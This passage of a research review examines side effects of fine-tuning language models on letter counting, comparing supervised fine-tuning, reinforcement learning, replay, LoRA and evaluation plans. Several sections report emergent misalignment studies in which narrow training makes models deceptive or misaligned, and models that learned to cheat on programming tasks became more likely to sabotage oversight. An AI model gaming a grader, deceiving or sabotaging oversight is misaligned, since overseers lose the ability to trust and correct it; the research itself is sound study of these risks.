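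| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The effect appears in most of these models, but its strength varies widely and has no clear relation to model size. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Qwen3.8-27B's small change may be due more to the training method than to the model. The researchers used LoRA, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers the added weights did not modify the part that carries information between tokens.

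Training on insecure code, which started this line of research, had little effect here. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, the average rate of misaligned answers across the eight models was 0.00 after this training. On the broader test, discrimination still shifted by 0.18. Each model trained only once on each dataset, with a small learning rate, so heavier training might have had a larger effect.

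The fall in coherence may mean that fine-tuning damaged the model, in which case some of its harmful answers may come from confusion or from forgetting its safety training, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. Discarding incoherent answers doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining ones may be unrepresentative.

Several results suggest that damage is not the main cause. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest shift but lost little capability, while Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much as Ministral and shifted far less. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned in 40% of its answers while 99% stayed coherent. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to forget, and training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

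The best evidence that the content of the answers caused the shift, and not just fine-tuning on those subjects, comes from controls. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the behaviour of these copies barely changed.

### The form of the question

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads like anything else a model learns, most strongly to inputs that resemble the training data. They object to the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They took 822 chat prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before the narrow training, they measured how far the model's internal state on each prompt was from its average state on the training prompts. After the training, a judge scored the model's answers for evil. Answers to prompts closer to the training prompts tended to score as more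 evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

That number makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It comes from whichever layer gave the best result and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. The judge's scores also correlated with human scores at only 0.60. Still, the relation appeared in all 12 combinations and was almost absent in the untrained models.

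The form of the training data also affected misalignment. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations. With the content held constant, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower for the code versions than for the advice versions. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a test question could also move the average score for its answers by dozens of points.

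Li and colleagues found evidence against the idea that one persona is responsible for all emergent misalignment. They tested a model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the persona direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If one persona were responsible, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

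They also compared trained models with models that had only been told to act evil. With the instruction, the correlation between the models' answers and distance averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models. The researchers take the average as proof that the two conditions differ, but the wide range makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a single switch turns a model evil. They don't rule out persona features, because how active each feature is could vary with the question, and the mixture of features could vary with the training dataset. Wang and colleagues had found that training on insecure code activated a different mixture than training on bad advice.

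Surface features of the training data can also make a model's recovery look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment with 35 training steps on secure code or correct health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery when they trained a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B on safe financial advice, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training made the model misaligned again.

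### Harmless data and correct answers

Letter counting differs from all these cases because the trained answers are correct. Saying that "strawberry" has three r's is harmless and fits a helpful speaker better than a malicious one. If the persona account is right, training on correct counts should not strengthen a toxic persona.

Researchers have tested whether harmless skill training changes behaviour, mostly through control experiments. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct answers in the areas where they had also used wrong ones, including code, science and mathematics, and found no emergent misalignment. The harmless controls of Domingues and colleagues are consistent with this result.

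This result is reassuring, but it may not apply to letter counting. GPT-4o had written the correct answers that Wang and colleagues used, so it already gave them a fairly high probability. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, the error G was small, so training on those answers had little effect on the model's other answers. Training a model on counts it gets wrong involves a larger error and so changes its other answers more.

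Harmless data that is less natural to the model can have wider effects. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, it became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for bad music, and separately on answers with scatological themes. On other questions, 5.88% and 4.52% of the models' coherent responses, respectively, were misaligned. Both rates are small compared with how much results can vary with the choice of judge, but they show that training data need not be malicious to produce a few per cent of misaligned answers.

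Neither Conde and colleagues nor Xu and Ma tested their letter-counting models for changes of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues' model left traces in its answers to unrelated instructions, but they tested only whether another copy of the model could learn to count from those answers. They did not test whether the model had become less honest or more harmful.

Training on wrong counts is one of two kinds of letter-counting run that would come closer to the harmful cases. Training on wrong mathematics answers made GPT-4o misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found that one such dataset produced a shift of 0.31 in deception, although no effect appeared on the original eight questions. A few mislabelled words would probably do no harm. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tried, misalignment became visible only when about a quarter of the answers were wrong for health advice, and three quarters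 for code.

The other is reinforcement learning in which a model can earn reward by cheating. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In letter counting, a model that settles on "three" and then writes out a false count to support it would be closer to this kind of cheating than one that makes a lucky guess, which is not cheating in this sense. A grader that checks only the final number would reward the false count.

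## Training choices that favour transfer over interference

A developer who wants a model to count letters can choose the training examples, where the answers come from, which weights to update, and whether to train at all. Researchers have tried few of these choices on letter counting, so most of the evidence comes from puzzles, arithmetic and science questions.

### Varied questions and related tasks

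If every training example asks for the number of r's in a word, a model can learn to count r's regardless of the rest of the question. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in models trained to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves were always called up, down, left and right in training, but the test prompts gave them new names.

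After training on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. When the researchers told it to use numbers for the moves but counted the old words as correct, it scored 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions for naming the moves, which had never changed in training.

Their remedy was to name the moves with random words in each training example and explain the names in the prompt. These are the percentages of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

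| Training | Usual names | Moves renamed as symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Bare answers, varied names | 91 | 84 | 9 |
| Written reasoning, fixed names | 100 | 22 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 |

Varying the names lowered the model's score on the ordinary puzzles by 7 points when it trained on answers alone, but did not lower it when it trained on written reasoning.

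Xu and Ma's copies of Llama 3 were each trained on one kind of question, so they too may have ignored a change of question. A researcher could check by comparing their wrong answers about different letters with the length of the word. If many matched, the model had ignored the change. The copy of GPT-4o trained only on r apparently did take account of the letter in the question, because it would have failed on far more than 12.6% of the words if it had given the number of r's when asked for a's.

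A developer can also add other tasks. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small networks on two or three tasks at once and kept the examples of one task short. In one experiment, the main task was to reverse a string of up to 16 characters and swap its upper and lower case. A network trained only on this task failed on longer strings. When they added separate reversing and case-swapping tasks with strings of up to 32 characters, the network could also do the combined task on longer strings. They saw the same pattern in a pretrained model with 360 million parameters.

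It is hard to guess which tasks will help. Training a network to reverse long strings did not help it copy them, although both tasks reproduce every character of the input. The gains also varied widely among five runs that differed only in the network's random starting weights. The tasks did not include letter counting.

In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) added 14 kinds of exercise to a model's original training. These included counting all the characters in a text, correcting typing errors and putting sentences back in order. Their models, with 500 million and 1 billion parameters, scored 1.6 to 2.8 points higher on a grammar test than models trained on ordinary text alone. That test doesn't involve spelling, so these gains don't show that counting every character helps a model count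 one letter.

The mixture of exercises seems to matter more than any single one. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models on one exercise at a time, restoring missing spaces lowered scores on word forms by up to 33 points, but training on the full set, which included that exercise, helped.

### Mixing in older material

Replay means including examples of what the model could already do in the new training. It works by changing the average gradient of each batch. Suppose a share λ of the batch is old material, with average gradient g_old, and the rest is letter counting, with average gradient g_new. After one small step of plain gradient descent:

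change in loss on old material ≈ −η [(1 − λ) g_new·g_old + λ |g_old|²]

If g_new·g_old is −2 and |g_old|² is 8, training on letter counting alone worsens performance on the old material. The two terms cancel when λ, the share of old material in the batch, is 0.2, and a larger share would improve that performance. When a model already does well on the old material, g_old is close to zero, so replay has little effect at first. As the new training does damage, g_old grows and replay starts to move the weights back.

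McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both of its word lists when they mixed the lists. Results from Yamaguchi and colleagues hint that plentiful ordinary text may also limit interference in language models. When ordinary text was plentiful, adding the exercises lowered the average score of their larger model, which had 1 billion parameters, by only 0.07 points on general benchmarks. When ordinary text was limited and the exercises replaced repeated readings of it, the average fell by 1.38 points. The researchers think this model needed the repetition to retain facts. They report only one run for each setting, so part of the difference may be chance. They also studied original training rather than fine-tuning.

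Replay requires extra computation and protects only the abilities that the old examples cover. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have its original training data, but they could instead use the untuned model's answers to a broad set of questions.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, rewarding a model on a single maths problem improved its answers to hundreds of others. Two studies from 2025 compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning more directly. One examines what a model forgets, and the other tests what it can do under new rules.

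In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies with each method, varying the settings, so that they could compare copies that had learned the new task equally well. With reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task, whereas with supervised fine-tuning they fell substantially, most of all after training on maths.

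To explain this, the researchers measured each copy's drift from the original model as the KL divergence of its answers from the original's, averaged over questions from the new task. In a small image classifier, drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. A developer can measure drift without testing any old abilities, so it is a useful early warning of forgetting.

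Reinforcement learning causes less drift because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers "2" to the strawberry question 60% of the time, spells the word out and reaches 3 in 30% of its attempts, and says "3" directly in the other 10%. If training keeps only the right answers, in their original proportions, the model will spell the word out 75% of the time and answer directly 25% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the bare answer would instead push the direct answer towards 100%. Both models would always be right, but their divergences from the original are different:

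- keeping all right answers: log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92
- always answering "3" directly: log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that is always right diverges least from the original when it keeps the original's relative probabilities for the right answers. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the new model to the original. In the image classifier, that direction predicted forgetting slightly less well (R² = 0.93).

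Two further experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training method. A variant that rewarded the model's own right answers and ignored its wrong ones preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how drift on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

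In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect a model's performance when the rules of a task change. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to follow street directions using compass points, then asked it to use left and right. The starting model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, and further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. In a card game where the jack, queen and king changed value, the score rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning.

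All the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise its answer format. The fall to 1.3% also looks much like the Sokoban failure. A model that keeps answering "north" when the only allowed answers are "left" and "right" will score almost nothing, even if its route is correct.

Lin and colleagues draw this conclusion, and in their table supervised fine-tuning with varied names and written reasoning beats reinforcement learning. But the comparison favours supervised fine-tuning less than it appears to, because the reasoning examples came from a model that had been through reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. Their reinforcement learning runs were also weak. The Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after supervised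 training on reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning questions. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but it matched reinforcement learning when both used the same number of solutions, about 138,000. Roughly 98,000 of the solutions used for fine-tuning had wrong final answers, which may have helped because they contained some correct steps. The best mixture of solutions produced a higher score than reinforcement learning, but 90% of the mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

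Answer format probably explains some of these differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning, and 1.1% when trained on a larger model's solutions instead. Blind guessing would get about 10%, so a model that scores 1.1% is mostly failing to give an answer the grader can read.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than gains new ones. The results on forgetting seem to hold up better than the claim that supervised fine-tuning only memorises. For a letter-counting fix, both lines of work favour training on correct answers produced by the model itself or a very similar one.

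Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each question and a reliable grader, and it cannot start if the model never gets an answer right.

### Training a procedure

A developer can train the model to spell a word out and count as it goes, instead of giving only the number. In the Sokoban table, training on written reasoning with varied names raised the score on harder problems, larger grids with two boxes, from 9% to 40%. The effect was greater in the card game, which Lin and colleagues also used. When the cards included numbers larger than any in training, Qwen scored 3% after training on bare answers and 84% after training on reasoning. Written reasoning did not replace variety, since a model trained on it with fixed names solved only 22% of the puzzles with renamed moves.

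In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library of programs that generate and mark more than 100 kinds of problem, so a model can practise without seeing the same problem twice. To look for wider transfer, they used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of problem and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its score from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry.

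Letter counting is one of the library's 32 algorithmic tasks, but it is not among the ten listed in the training configuration printed for this experiment. The closest of those ten are a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and a task that applies rules to strings. The results therefore don't show that practice at counting letters improves algebra.

Some of the gain may again come from learning the answer format. The researchers gave a bonus for correctly formatted answers during training, and rewards rose sharply at the start as the model learned the format. They left the bonus out of the test scores, but an answer still has to be readable to count as correct. Before this training, the same model scored 48.5% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, so its 0.8% in geometry may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

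The gains on outside tests were uneven. Training on the library's maths tasks raised Qwen's MATH score by 9.7 points but raised a similar-sized Llama model's by only 1.1, which is within sampling error. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, also within sampling error.

The order of practice may matter too. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones each time it scored above 70%. It learned faster than a model that practised on all lengths from the start, and did better in the end, even on the longest words. The same schedule would be easy to try for counting letters.

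Written procedures make answers longer and slower, and a model may apply them to the wrong question, as Llama 3 perhaps did.

### Restricting the update

A developer can also limit how the weights change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. Training can then change W in at most 8 independent directions.

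Restricting a weight update to a few directions saves memory, but it does not guarantee that other answers stay the same, because the update can still be large. ROME changes a matrix in only one direction, yet a few of its edits ruined whole models. Xu and Ma used LoRA, and their models still lost up to 35 points on other questions about letters.

A penalty on the distance between the new and old weights limits how much training changes the weights. In the image classifier that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, three measures of weight change each accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for change in the answers. This suggests penalising changes in answers rather than in weights. In Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiments, both kinds of penalty helped a model trained on bare answers cope with new instructions, but less than training on varied instructions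 did. Both could also slightly lower the model's scores on ordinary and harder puzzles.

Freezing the parts that two tasks share helped Li and colleagues' models retain the second task, though without a control that froze other parts. A more targeted approach removes only the portion of an update that conflicts with an old task. If g_new·g_old is negative, the developer replaces g_new with

g_new − (g_new·g_old / |g_old|²) g_old

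For example, let g_new be (3, 1) and g_old be (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a step on the new task would harm the old one. The formula gives (2, 2), whose dot product with g_old is zero. Its dot product with g_new is 8, down from 10 for the original step, so the step makes 20% less progress on the new task. This loss grows as the tasks conflict more directly, and if their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the step becomes zero.

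AlphaEdit applies a related idea to single edits. Both methods protect only the examples used to calculate the protection. The gradient method's protection also holds only for small steps, and the Adam optimizer can bring the conflict back unless the developer corrects the final step.

### Changing what the model receives

Training on letter counting asks a model to work around its tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* instead describes a model that receives spelling information along with each token. The researchers gave every possible byte its own embedding, rotated each one according to its position in the token, and averaged the result with the token's usual embedding:

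embedding = ½ [token embedding + (1/α) × sum of the rotated embeddings of the first 16 bytes]

The constant α keeps the two halves about equal in size. The rotation lets the model distinguish "raw" from "war", which contain the same letters.

They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order, with and without this change. In the largest pair, with about 900 million parameters, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% for counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% for naming the letter at a given position. Neither model could reverse any of 100 words, and both usually wrote the word forwards.

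These gains do not show that the model can count, though the new embeddings may give it better information about spelling. The description of the counting test does not mention balancing the answers, so a model could probably have scored well above 27.4% by always answering "one" if the testers picked letters from the word, or "zero" if they picked from the whole alphabet.

The effect on other abilities is more encouraging, with most general benchmark scores rising slightly. The researchers estimate that a standard model would need about 8% more computation to predict text equally well. The advantage did not shrink when they trained a smaller pair of models on ten times as much text. However, a developer has to make this change before the original training. Zhang and colleagues' conversion to bytes can start from an existing model, but it still requires retraining all the weights.

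### Running a program

The model can also leave the counting to a computer. In Python, one line is enough:

"strawberry".count("r")

Xu and Ma's programming models counted letters perfectly using a program. The program works for any word and any letter, and using it doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot interfere with other answers.

Counting letters with a program can still give the wrong answer. Python treats "R" and "r" as different characters, so a program that counts r's finds only two in "Raspberry" unless it first converts the word to lower case. The model also has to use a program when one is needed, and the product has to let it run code, which requires a secure environment and adds a delay. Fine-tuning the model to call the program more often is also narrow training and carries the same risk of side effects. A developer could avoid this by putting the instruction in the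 system prompt instead.

### Checking a letter-counting fix

Suppose a developer has trained a model to count r's and wants to know what else changed. The developer should set aside all the test items before training and give the same items to the model before and after. The following plan is for a model whose answers a computer can mark, apart from the behaviour questions:

| What to test | Examples | Items |
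|---|---|---|
| New words | r's in "cranberry" and "outlaw" | 800 |
| New letters | e's in "seventeen" | 800 |
| New forms of question | whether "strawberry" has more r's than "blueberry" | 800 |
| Related tasks | word length, different letters, the fifth letter, spelling backwards | 800 for each |
| General benchmarks | knowledge, maths, code, translation, following instructions | 8,000 in total |
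| Behaviour | open questions about advice, honesty and power | at least 300 |

About 800 items are enough for the letter tests, because they can reveal a difference of about 5 points and the changes in earlier experiments were often large. Each answer should be correct for an equal number of items, and the developer should calculate the scores a model would get by guessing from word length or by always giving the same answer. Some of the new words should consist of tokens that never appeared in training. If the model improves only on words made of tokens from training, it has probably memorised the number of r's in each token.

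Each related task should be asked in several wordings, since Llama 3's scores changed by up to 61 points when Xu and Ma reworded a question. Checking whether the wrong answers would be correct for the trained question can also help. For example, a model trained to count r's may still be counting them if it says there is one e in "three".

Detecting a one-point loss on general benchmarks takes many more items. Let b be the share of items that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and c the share that went the other way. The loss is b − c, and the number of items needed is about

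n = 7.84 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss at the usual 5% significance level. If 5.5% of items went from right to wrong and 4.5% went from wrong to right, the loss would be one point and the developer would need about 7,800 items to detect it. For the same one-point loss, the developer would need about 3,900 items if only 5% changed and about 15,700 if 20% changed. A pilot test with a few hundred items would roughly estimate the percentage that change.

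Testing on the same items before and after training greatly reduces the number of items needed. With a fresh sample for each test and a score near 70%, the developer would need about 33,000 items before training and another 33,000 after it. Single benchmarks are often too small. Stojanovski and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.2 points on GSM8K, so two scores treated as separate samples would have to differ by more than 3 points to be distinguished from chance variation.

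The developer should also look at each benchmark separately. If maths makes up a tenth of the items, a 10-point loss in maths lowers the overall score by only one point. However, some low scores may be due to chance. The plan contains nine comparisons, counting each related task once. If they were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. Repeating any worrying test on new items would catch most false alarms.

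Tests of behaviour need to detect rare harmful answers. If training makes a model give harmful answers 1% of the time, 300 questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The questions should all be different, and the same judge should score the answers from before and after training without knowing which are which. A person should then read the answers marked as harmful, because automatic judges are wrong well over 1% of the time.

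Testing one trained model is enough to decide whether to release it. To recommend the training method, the developer would have to train several copies with different random seeds and put each one through the whole plan, because another run on the same data could turn out differently. Cai and colleagues found such differences among their five runs.
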